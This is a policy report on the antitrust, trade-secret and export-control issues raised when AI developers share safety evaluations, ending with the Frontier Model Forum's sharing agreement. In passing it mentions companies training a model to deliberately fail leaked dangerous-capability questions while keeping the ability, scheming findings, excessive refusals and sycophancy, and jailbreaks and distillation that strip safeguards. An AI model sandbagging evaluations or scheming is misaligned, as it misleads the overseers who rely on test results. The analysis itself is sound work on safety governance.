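Companies that set safety standards together face a related problem. The Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the tubing that protects electrical wires. A private association wrote a safety code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The code approved steel tubing, and a manufacturer of plastic tubing asked the association to approve its product too. The steel companies and their allies recruited new members to pack the association's 1980 annual meeting and vote the proposal down.

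The largest steel-tubing producer claimed the immunity that protects people who lobby the government. The Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. Following the letter of the association's rules did not protect the producer. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition, but only where safeguards stop interested members from biasing them.

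The Department of Justice still takes a similar view. It has said that accreditation standards imposed by a private veterinary association are not exempt from antitrust law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights Fourth Quarter 2025* (2026). AI companies that wrote a safety standard therefore could not rely on its subject matter to protect them from antitrust claims, particularly if the standard excluded a cheaper competitor.

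These cases allow a good defence of information sharing. A developer that shares a biological finding can argue that it helps every recipient make a better product, and that the companies will still compete to sell those products. It doesn't need to argue that competition is dangerous. In *Gypsum*, the Court recognised that shared information can strengthen competition. Even in the engineers' case, it accepted that ethical rules may promote competition, and left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

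Felstead similarly thinks that companies are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing one another's models, sharing incident reports or building models together, and that most such work would probably survive the rule of reason. That seems right if each company remains free to decide what to do with the information. The argument is no longer convincing once the companies agree on a common response, because the agreement replaces the separate decisions that competition is supposed to produce.

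### How risky is each step of the ladder?

No court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI evaluation results. The assessments in this table are estimates for cases where the model is unreleased and the companies do not discuss prices or launch dates.

| What the companies do | What a rival may learn about the business | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Give a bare warning | That a capable new model exists | Low risk |
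| Share a score | Roughly how capable it is | Low to moderate risk |
| Share the method and test questions | Little about any product | Low risk |
| Share transcripts and prompts | How the model behaves, including its weaknesses | Moderate risk |
| Give access to the model | Its strengths and how close it is to release | The riskiest form of exchange, though probably still under the rule of reason |
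| Agree on a common danger threshold | Which results each company considers serious | Depends on whether the threshold obliges anyone to act |
| Agree to delay a release | When rivals will and will not compete | Serious risk under the per se rule |

More detail does not always mean more legal risk. A full set of test questions may run to hundreds of pages and reveal nothing about an unreleased product, while the one-line message "we launch in March" could help a competitor time its own launch. The method and test questions are probably safer to share than a score, even though they come higher on the ladder.

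Access to a pre-release model is the hardest exchange to make safe because, as Felstead notes, a rival may learn market-sensitive facts from the model itself. A company could limit this by giving access only to the rival's safety researchers, forbidding them to brief their product teams, and restricting their tests to the hazard in question. It could also share only the relevant passages of transcripts. These precautions would strengthen its case under the rule of reason, where a court will ask why the rival needed what it received.

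Developers risk breaking competition law if they discuss prices or how to divide the market, even in a safety meeting. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research. That is price fixing, and the worthy purpose is no defence. He also warns against dividing the market, for instance by having one company serve businesses and the other serve consumers to avoid duplicating effort.

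### When does a warning turn into a pause?

If several developers agree to treat a score of 60% on the biological test as the sign of a capability of concern, but each remains free to decide how to respond, they have written a technical standard. A court would probably judge it by the rule of reason. They would still have to be fair to competitors outside the group. For instance, a standard that required developers to monitor every user would exclude companies that let customers download their models, and those companies could make much the same complaint as the manufacturer of plastic tubing.

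If the developers also agree that nobody will release a model that scores above 60%, they have agreed to restrict output. The Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule. Felstead sets out some exceptions the Court has left. Judges may hesitate to apply the rule if they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or if the product could not exist without some cooperation. Sports leagues, for example, need common rules to hold matches. AI companies can sell models without agreeing when to release them, so they would have to rely mainly on the novelty of the arrangement.

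A 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett shows how a scheme for sharing findings can become a restriction. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify the others. They would then stop work on similar models, and everyone would resume only once adequate safeguards were in place. The notice resembles a bare warning, the least risky kind of sharing. The antitrust problem comes from the recipients' promise to stop work when they receive it.

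Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the risk of each. If companies pause voluntarily under public pressure alone, the risk is low because they have no agreement. A contract between them to pause carries a considerable risk of per se treatment. They could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor, which would tell all of them to pause when one company's model failed. Felstead thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests would make this version easier to defend, but one company's failure would still keep another company's product off the market. If legislation required the pause, the companies could comply without violating antitrust law.

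In June 2026, Felstead responded to an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. He points out that a pause is more likely to work if companies make commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and penalize any that defect. But a plaintiff could use each of these steps to prove that an agreement existed.

OpenAI's charter raises a similar question. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But Felstead observes that the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the arrangement might then be an agreement to restrict output.

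Companies can also create antitrust risk without signing anything. Suppose the developer in the biological case warns a rival on Monday, and by Friday both have postponed their launches. Two companies do not break Section 1 just by behaving alike, but Sotomayor notes that a court may treat an exchange of information as evidence of a hidden agreement. The developer would be wise to describe the hazard and leave out its release plans. The rival should run its own test, make its own decision, and record its reasons.

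### How do EU and UK law differ?

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit technical development, so a joint pause on training new models would be an obvious target for enforcement.

Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a full agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), representatives of five Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed cutting their payments to dealers. The EU Court of Justice ruled that one meeting could be enough for a concerted practice, and that judges may presume that companies which stay in the market take account of what they have learned from a competitor. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which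 explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors, apply similar reasoning to one-way disclosures. A developer that receives a rival's launch plan may be at risk even if it gives nothing in return, unless it makes clear that it does not want such information.

In *Banco BPN* (2024), the Court considered Portuguese banks that had exchanged lending volumes and planned loan terms. It confirmed that an exchange of information can restrict competition "by object" even when it isn't part of a wider cartel, which means that a regulator doesn't have to prove any actual effect. The information must be confidential and strategic, meaning that it reveals what a competitor intends to do in the market. A new model's release date would probably qualify, but a method for testing whether models help with biological weapons probably would not. An evaluation score falls somewhere in between.

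A case about car emissions is the closest European parallel to AI safety talks. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and they agreed not to compete on using it to the full. But the Commission told them they could standardise the filler neck for the cleaning fluid and develop dosing software together. AI developers could expect similar treatment, which would let them build tests together but not agree on how safe their products will be.

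Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) if they meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Each restriction must be indispensable, and the companies must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. On paper, this leaves more room for safety arguments than US law does, because it expressly counts technical progress. Regulation 2023/1066, which exempts some joint research in advance, takes the same approach. Felstead quotes its statement that companies are most likely to promote progress when they contribute complementary skills.

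The conditions would still be hard for a pause to meet. Preventing a pandemic benefits everyone, including the developers' customers, but the companies would need evidence that the pause would prevent one and that nothing less restrictive would work. If all the leading developers took part, they would also struggle to show that enough competition remained. An exchange of findings would be much more likely to meet the conditions, since each company could still choose when to release its products.

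The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Private claimants in Europe can recover their actual losses, but not triple damages.

In the UK, the Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition and exemption, and the Competition and Markets Authority can also impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. British courts still generally follow EU rulings from before the end of the Brexit transition, including *T-Mobile Netherlands*. They may consider later rulings, such as *Banco BPN*, but need not follow them. The leading developers sell their models in the US, EU and UK, so a single private exchange could come under the law of all three, and approval from one authority would not bind the others.

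## What intellectual property and secrets could a shared evaluation give away?

A developer could lose some of its trade secrets by sharing evaluation results, even in an exchange that every competition authority would accept. Some of the shared information would also be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. Companies can reduce most of these risks by contract or by sharing less, though several of these precautions make the findings less useful.

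### How trade-secret protection works

The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* gave owners of trade secrets the right to sue in U.S. federal court. The definition in the United States Code (*§1839. Definitions*, 2021) covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods and computer code. The information must be valuable, carefully kept secret, and not readily discoverable by rivals through proper means. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration, and its protection lasts only while it stays secret.

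A rival misappropriates a secret if it knowingly acquires it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a promise of confidentiality. It also misappropriates a secret if it received it under a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use, then uses or discloses it without consent. A competitor that receives test prompts for safety work and uses them to improve its coding product could therefore be liable, even though it got them honestly. The Act allows companies to reverse engineer a product (study it to learn how it works) or reach the same idea independently.

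A court can order the rival to stop and award the owner either its losses plus any further gain the rival made, or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice that amount.

Safety test results can qualify as trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) concerned health, safety and environmental data that Monsanto had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data, which it also used to develop other products. The Supreme Court held that the data was property to the extent that state law treated it as a trade secret. But companies worry about another rule the Court stated, that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right.

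Courts don't always apply that rule strictly. In *United States v. Liew*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld convictions for trade-secret theft even though a competitor had acquired the secret and had no duty to keep it confidential. Seyfarth's *Trade Secrets May Retain Protections Despite Disclosure to Single Competitor* (2017) notes that the court checked only for plain error by the trial judge, so the case is weak support for a company that shares carelessly.

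Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026) describes a satellite company that showed investors confidential photographs without a signed agreement. The judge let part of the company's claim proceed because the investors might have understood that they should keep the photographs private. Two safety researchers on a call might have a similar understanding, but their employers would not want to rely on proving it at trial.

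A trade secret's owner must also prove that rivals could not readily have found the information themselves. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had put that burden on the defendant, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not Readily Ascertainable*. The requirement makes it harder to protect prompts for a released model, since customers may discover them by trial and error. Findings about a pre-release model should be easier to protect, because outsiders can't test it.

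### What can a confidentiality agreement repair?

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) creates the duty of secrecy that trade-secret protection depends on. It can also cover sensitive information that isn't a trade secret. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Trade Secrets* (Gordon, 2021) suggests defining the permitted uses carefully when the recipient is a competitor, for example by banning reverse engineering.

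Companies can still lose their secrets by failing to follow their own agreement. Convolve, a technology company, presented information orally under an NDA that required it to confirm in writing that the discussions were confidential. It didn't, and a federal appeals court ruled that it had lost all trade-secret protection when it disclosed the information, as Alston & Bird's *Convolve, Inc. v. Compaq Computer Corp* (2013) explains. Safety teams could easily make the same mistake when discussing an alarming result on a hurried call.

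Confidentiality agreements can also expire. In *BladeRoom Group Ltd. v. Emerson Electric* (2021), two competing data centre designers had signed an NDA while discussing a takeover. Emerson later won a contract from Facebook, and BladeRoom accused it of copying. A jury awarded BladeRoom $30 million, and the judge added $30 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial because, under the NDA's terms, the duty of secrecy ended after two years. Although two years is a long time for an AI model, a good private test may stay useful for longer, and instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after an agreement expires.

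An agreement can't make a researcher forget what she has read. Suppose she learns from a rival's evaluation that splitting a task into stages, with a separate checking step, greatly improves a model's score. A month later she does the same thing for a customer-service product, perhaps without remembering where she got the idea. Gordon points out that an NDA therefore needs a duty of secrecy that continues after the recipient has returned or destroyed every document.

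Some NDAs include a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's staff use information they remember unaided. Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs. Feedback Licenses* (2025) says such clauses usually exclude written material and do not transfer ownership of the underlying intellectual property. They protect researchers from accusations but leave the discloser less protected. Wyrick Robbins' *Nondisclosure Agreements Understanding the Risks and Benefits of a Residuals Clause* warns that a broad clause could undermine the whole agreement or destroy trade-secret protection.

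Leaving the clause out also causes trouble, because a strict ban on using remembered information would defeat the purpose of sharing a safety finding, which is for the recipient to learn from it. A sensible compromise would let the recipient use the safety lesson freely but bar it from using the prompts, scores or product plans in other work.

Enforcing even a clear ban would be difficult. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a particular stolen file had shaped a frontier model, since even developers can't fully explain how their models work. Courts do accept circumstantial evidence. In a dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide won a preliminary injunction against AllRide partly because an expert testified that AllRide could not have developed its advanced driving abilities independently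 in the ten weeks after a former WeRide employee left. But AI developers improve their models so often that one sudden gain is weak evidence of theft.

Sharing also creates a risk for the recipient. A company that improves its model soon after seeing a rival's methods may have to show that it had the idea first, so its lawyers may prefer that it never see those methods.

### What does each step of the ladder reveal?

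A rival that receives a bare warning learns that the developer has a model capable of the task, which means current methods can achieve it. That might help the rival decide where to invest, but a one-line message doesn't contain enough information to copy the ability. The developer also wants the rival to act on the warning, and using a secret with its owner's consent is not misappropriation.

A single score reveals little, but a set of scores gives a profile of the model. If a developer shared its results in biology, cybersecurity and programming, a competitor could see the likely strengths and weaknesses of the next product. Results from successive versions would also show how quickly the model was improving. A full round of final safety tests suggests that a launch is close.

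Sharing the method carries little antitrust risk but may give away a commercial advantage, because the prompts and software tools that got the best score may also improve a model's performance on work that customers pay for.

Transcripts show how a model approaches a task, often including its written reasoning. A competitor may be able to infer what the developer rewarded in training or which tools it trained the model to use. Transcripts also record embarrassing failures, so a salesperson could show a bank a conversation in which a simple jailbreak worked on a rival's model. The developers could agree not to use shared material in marketing, but a broader promise never to criticise one another's products might raise an antitrust problem.

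A recipient could also use transcripts for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum's members are also worried about distillation by Chinese companies. In the biological case, transcripts of expert help could teach another model to give the same help and never refuse.

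The commercial risk depends largely on how many transcripts are shared and what they contain. A few dozen conversations chosen for their failures would probably do little to improve a rival's model. Tens of thousands of difficult programming tasks, with the model's full reasoning, would be much more useful. If the model is unreleased, everything in the transcripts would be new to a rival. Paying customers can already collect answers from a released model, so sharing adds mostly the reasoning that developers hide from customers and the answers that safeguards would have blocked.

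Access to a model lets the recipient produce transcripts on any subject. It doesn't normally include the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a rival would need to copy the model outright. The owner can limit the number of requests and check its logs for work unrelated to the agreed tests. But this arrangement also exposes the tester's secrets, because its private questions pass through the owner's servers.

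### How can sharing spoil the test?

Shared questions lose their value once a model has been trained on the answers, and they can end up in a later model's training data through a website, a research paper or a company's records.

Suppose a rival's model can answer 40% of the 50 biology questions without having seen the answers, and the developer treats a score of 60% as the sign of a capability of concern. If the model has memorised the answers to 20 questions, it gets those right, plus 40% of the other 30, which is 12. It then scores 32 out of 50, or 64%, which is above the threshold even though the model is no more able to help someone make a weapon.

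After a few false alarms of this kind, staff could dismiss a real one. Leaked behaviour tests are probably worse, because a model that has learned the expected responses looks safer than it is. A company could also cheat on a dangerous-capability test by training its model to fail the leaked questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

The developer can protect itself by sharing 20 questions and keeping 30 private. In the example, the model would score 100% on the shared questions and 40% on the private ones, and the gap would reveal the problem. However, a score based on 30 questions is less precise than one based on all 50. For a model with a true score of 40%, the standard error, a measure of random variation, rises from about 7 percentage points to about 9.

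### Who owns the questions and the results?

A developer may not have the right to share a test that outside specialists wrote. In the satellite dispute, one company had also passed a second document to a third party without the owner's permission. The company argued that this was harmless because the recipient had signed an NDA. Faegre Drinker reports that the judge disagreed, finding that the disclosure was still misappropriation, though the NDA might reduce the damages. A developer that lent a contractor's private biology test to a competitor could face the same claim, even if the competitor guarded the test carefully.

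Copyright can separately protect the wording of the questions, though not the facts or ideas behind them. The licence for a test therefore needs to cover who may adapt the test, who may publish the scores, and whether the developer may lend the test to a competitor. When one company tests another's model, the transcript contains the tester's prompts and the owner's outputs, so the two should settle in advance who may keep or publish it. They should also agree on who may use suggested improvements. Morgan Lewis describes feedback licences, which let a company use suggestions without negotiating over each one. Such a licence would let the test's author adopt a rival's corrections.

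### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access

In 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access to Claude. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes the terms Anthropic relied on, which prohibit customers from reverse engineering Claude or using it "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models without Anthropic's express approval.

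OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models, according to WIRED reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The comparisons covered programming, creative writing, and harmful subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools.

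OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic promised to keep OpenAI's access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That exception suggests that Anthropic objected to product development, not to testing itself. But one test can serve both purposes. A programming test helps a company judge how useful a rival's model would be in a cyberattack and also shows how far the company's own product has to improve. Read literally, the terms might even stop a competitor from training its model on good examples of Claude refusing dangerous requests. Since Anthropic can approve exceptions, two companies could avoid most of these problems by listing the permitted uses before they start.

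### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI took confidential information with them, including source code for xAI's Grok chatbot. Beck Reed Riden counts eight engineers and executives who allegedly left for OpenAI in one summer.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. xAI revised its complaint, and on 15 June Lin dismissed it without allowing another revision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. She also ruled that asking a new employee to talk about past work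 is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

On 13 July, xAI gave notice that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. There appears to be no decision yet on the appeal or the costs.

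The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reads the June ruling as holding that the complaint described, at most, a company passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation. A company that merely hears a rival's secret is therefore in a fairly strong legal position. A partner in a shared evaluation would be at greater legal risk, because it would normally have promised to limit how it used what it learned.

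OpenAI also faces a suit that Apple filed on 10 July over alleged theft of hardware secrets. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI.

None of these disputes began with companies exchanging safety results. The disputes suggest that developers lose more know-how when staff change jobs than they would in a carefully limited evaluation. This may not persuade a company's lawyers, because they can easily refuse to share a transcript even though they can't stop an engineer from leaving.

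### Commercial value, danger and export control

Developers may keep a result secret because it is commercially valuable, because it could be dangerous if it spread, or because export-control law may restrict who can receive it. People often confuse these reasons, but the estimates in this table show how much they can differ.

| Item | Commercial value | Danger if it spreads | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
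| Planned release date | High | Very low | Unlikely to apply |
| Score on the biological test | Some | Low | Unlikely to apply |
| General prompting method | High | Usually low | Unlikely to apply |
| Transcript of help with a pathogen | Low | High | May apply |
| Working attack on a software flaw | Low for most AI products | High until users install a fix | May apply |

A company can choose to disclose its own commercial secrets, and if a rival misuses them, damages can make up for much of the loss. Damages help little with an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could enable serious harm, because the victims may be members of the public and nobody can take the knowledge back. Safety then depends on how few people see the material and how well they protect it.

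Some hazards decrease with time. A software attack is much less dangerous once users have installed the fix, but a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous even after the developer has repaired its model. A company might also cite danger to hide an embarrassing result. A good check is to ask whether the company could safely release a summary.

Under US export rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The company may need a government licence even if the information's owner consents and the recipient signs an NDA. Frontier developers employ researchers from many countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The rules generally don't cover published information, so a company could in principle be free to publish a finding but need permission to show it privately to a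 rival's foreign staff.

Most scores and warnings probably contain nothing that these rules control, but Meserole still asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. His request is evidence that the industry is uncertain, though he gave no example of an exchange that export controls had prevented.

### Which precautions would help?

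Companies can start with limited-use terms, and the Forum already has rules of this kind for its members. A contract could let the recipient use a finding only to test and repair its own models, forbid training on transcripts, and name the people who may read them. Detecting a breach is harder. Beck Reed Riden describes a case in which the software company Autodesk pointed to identical bugs in a competitor's product as evidence of copying. An AI developer could put distinctive but harmless errors in the transcripts it shares and look for them later in the rival's model.

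Sharing summary results gives away less than sharing transcripts. The developer could report only that its model crossed a danger threshold, without giving the score or the prompts. But summaries can mislead, as the marking errors in the 2025 exercise showed. The developer could start with a summary and release a few edited transcripts if the rival couldn't reproduce the problem.

Keeping the recipient's safety researchers apart from its product teams would protect trade secrets as well as reduce antitrust risk. Businesses planning a merger often use a "clean team" like this to handle confidential data. AI developers could also agree on a waiting period before those researchers move to product work. They would need to write the waiting period into the contract because, as Beck Reed Riden explains, California courts do not assume that someone who knows a secret will inevitably use it in a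 new job. The separation can't be complete, because whoever trains the recipient's model has to learn enough to fix it.

For a biological hazard, it may be best for each company to test its own model. The developer sends 20 questions and keeps the other 30. The rival runs them on its pre-release model inside its own systems, so neither company sees the other's transcripts. The rival could still get a falsely low score if it prompts the model badly, so the developer may have to reveal some of its elicitation method. The developer would also have to trust any result the rival reported, but the rival doesn't need to report anything if the only aim is for it to discover the hazard in its own model.

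## Can the Frontier Model Forum serve as the venue?

The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential channel through which six leading developers can send each other safety findings. Its terms deal with many of the antitrust and trade-secret problems, and a developer that wants to warn its rivals could use it today. But no member has to send anything, and outsiders can't tell how much they send.

### Who runs the Forum?

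Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good safety practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on large-scale threats such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it is better suited to sharing findings about dangerous capabilities than about everyday faults such as sycophancy.

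The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policies. He then asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, which is fairly close to advocating a policy.

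Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in FY 2024 and $3 million in FY 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member, which is very little for companies of this size.

Each member company has one representative on the Frontier Model Forum's board. Most representatives work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum's *Our purpose* says the founders also planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the annual report lists only the company representatives. The member companies therefore control the body that would ask them for evaluation results, including any they might find awkward to disclose.

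To join, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer a few months behind the leaders could qualify. In the 2024 version of its *Membership* page, the Forum also asked applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

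### The March 2025 agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, it had spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The sharing is voluntary, confidential and restricted to members. It covers three kinds of information:

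- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, how they operate and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** include helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

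Before the agreement, the Forum had taken the more modest step of helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. This drew attention to findings that the companies were publishing anyway.

The agreement would cover only some of what OpenAI and Anthropic learned in their 2025 exercise. The jailbreaks clearly count as vulnerabilities. The scheming results might count as evidence about autonomy. Sycophancy and excessive refusals don't fit easily into any of the three categories, even though they affect many more users than biological weapons do.

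The agreement also doesn't cover prices, customers or launch dates, which is an advantage under competition law. Members of a trade association can still break antitrust law at its meetings, and no competition authority appears to have publicly approved the agreement.

### What may recipients do with the information?

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses.

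| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Detecting attacks and building up intelligence about attackers |
| Safe development of models | Changing how a company builds its models to close known safety gaps, including by training on synthetic data |
| Incident response | Preparing plans and countermeasures for safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Improving benchmarks and red-teaming that look for safety and security risks |
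| Safeguards | Strengthening defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advancing research, including independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Revising internal safety policies, governance and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting misuse, unauthorised access or abnormal behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems |

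The permitted uses all concern safety or security, so a company may not use a rival's finding to improve a commercial product, write an advertisement or plan a launch.

Permission to train on synthetic data (examples that a model or program generates) is the hardest to police. Suppose Meta shares a jailbreak, and Google generates thousands of variations and trains its own model to refuse them. That is probably the best use of the jailbreak, and a complete ban on training would prevent it. But a company could also use transcripts of expert biological help to make its own model better at biology. The two uses look much alike from outside and differ mainly in the company's purpose. A developer sharing transcripts would want more specific terms than these.

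### How would the biological finding travel?

Suppose the developer in the invented biological case, whose pre-release model scored 70%, belongs to the Forum.

The finding qualifies as a capability of concern. The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement don't limit it to released models, so the developer could share the finding months before launch.

The developer then decides whether to share the result. No published rule sets a deadline for sharing or a level of danger at which a member must share. The Forum's earlier brief on biological evaluations offers some non-binding guidance on how much to share.

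The potential recipients are the other five members. It is not publicly known whether the sender can choose among them or every message goes to all five. The Frontier Model Forum says it brings together the teams that work directly on technical fixes, so the finding should reach safety researchers rather than product planners.

Suppose the developer sends a warning, the score and 20 of its 50 questions. The "Model Evaluations" heading allows a recipient to run the questions on its own unreleased model. If that model also scores highly, the recipient can build a filter for similar requests, train the model to refuse them and revise its danger threshold. The recipient cannot pass the prompting method to colleagues building a laboratory assistant to sell to drug companies.

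Each company then decides for itself about release. None of the nine uses provides for a joint delay, so the scheme involves sharing a warning rather than agreeing on a response, which is safer under antitrust law. The public documents don't mention any duty for recipients to tell the sender what they found.

This channel would not reach governments or companies outside the Forum. Meserole notes that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The developer could therefore warn officials separately.

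### What have members actually exchanged?

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In its May brief, the Forum added that the first year of sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

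If this account is accurate, members have privately exchanged fairly detailed material. A jailbreak collection probably contains prompts, which are on the fourth step of the ladder, and the evaluation datasets are on the third. But the specific examples are all flaws, defences or test materials. The Forum has given no example of a company telling its rivals that one of its models had acquired a dangerous ability, the kind of disclosure the biological case requires.

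Outsiders can check very little of this. Neither the agreement nor any count of exchanges appears to be public. The Forum has not identified a flaw that one member fixed because of another's report, and it has not disclosed how quickly reports arrive or whether all six members contribute. Its description would still be true if one company had supplied every jailbreak and the other five had only received them.

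Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since publishing a jailbreak before they have fixed the problem helps attackers. But attackers would learn almost nothing from annual totals for each category or from the number of members that contributed. With those figures, outsiders could at least see whether the companies use the capabilities-of-concern category.

The Forum's research funding is easier to check. The Forum now manages the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million from its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, many with original photographs or microscope images. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. Another grantee wrote about 1,000 prompts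 on bacterial threats and was waiting for a review of information hazards before publishing them.

Commissioning tests this way avoids part of the trade-secret problem, because no company has to give up a test it paid for. It also gives members scores they can compare. But a company that runs the virology test still decides whether to tell anyone its score.

### Distillation as a test case

The best evidence of what members will discuss is about distillation. Google and OpenAI each published material about it on 12 February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on distillation on 23 February, the same day Anthropic published its own account.

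On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun working together against Chinese competitors. People familiar with the matter said the companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that violated their terms of service.

Two months later, Meserole gave what sounds like a different account to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* page lists him as a witness for 4 June, and Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, provides a lightly edited transcript. Meserole told Representative Vince Fong that the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many companies. He said the Forum had been cautious, because of antitrust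 law, "to even have a conversation about how to identify distillation", and added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

He made the same point later when the chairman, Andy Ogles, asked whether antitrust law needed reform. Meserole's written testimony is milder. He writes in a footnote that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, but he does not mention that the Forum had avoided the subject of countermeasures.

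The two accounts are mostly compatible. Bloomberg's headline says the companies are uniting to "combat" copying, but its specific claim about the Forum is about detection, and Meserole also said members had discussed that. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies could detect distillation by telling each other which accounts and networks are sending suspicious requests. It also suggested sharing hashed prompts, which are scrambled versions that let another company look for matches without reading the originals.

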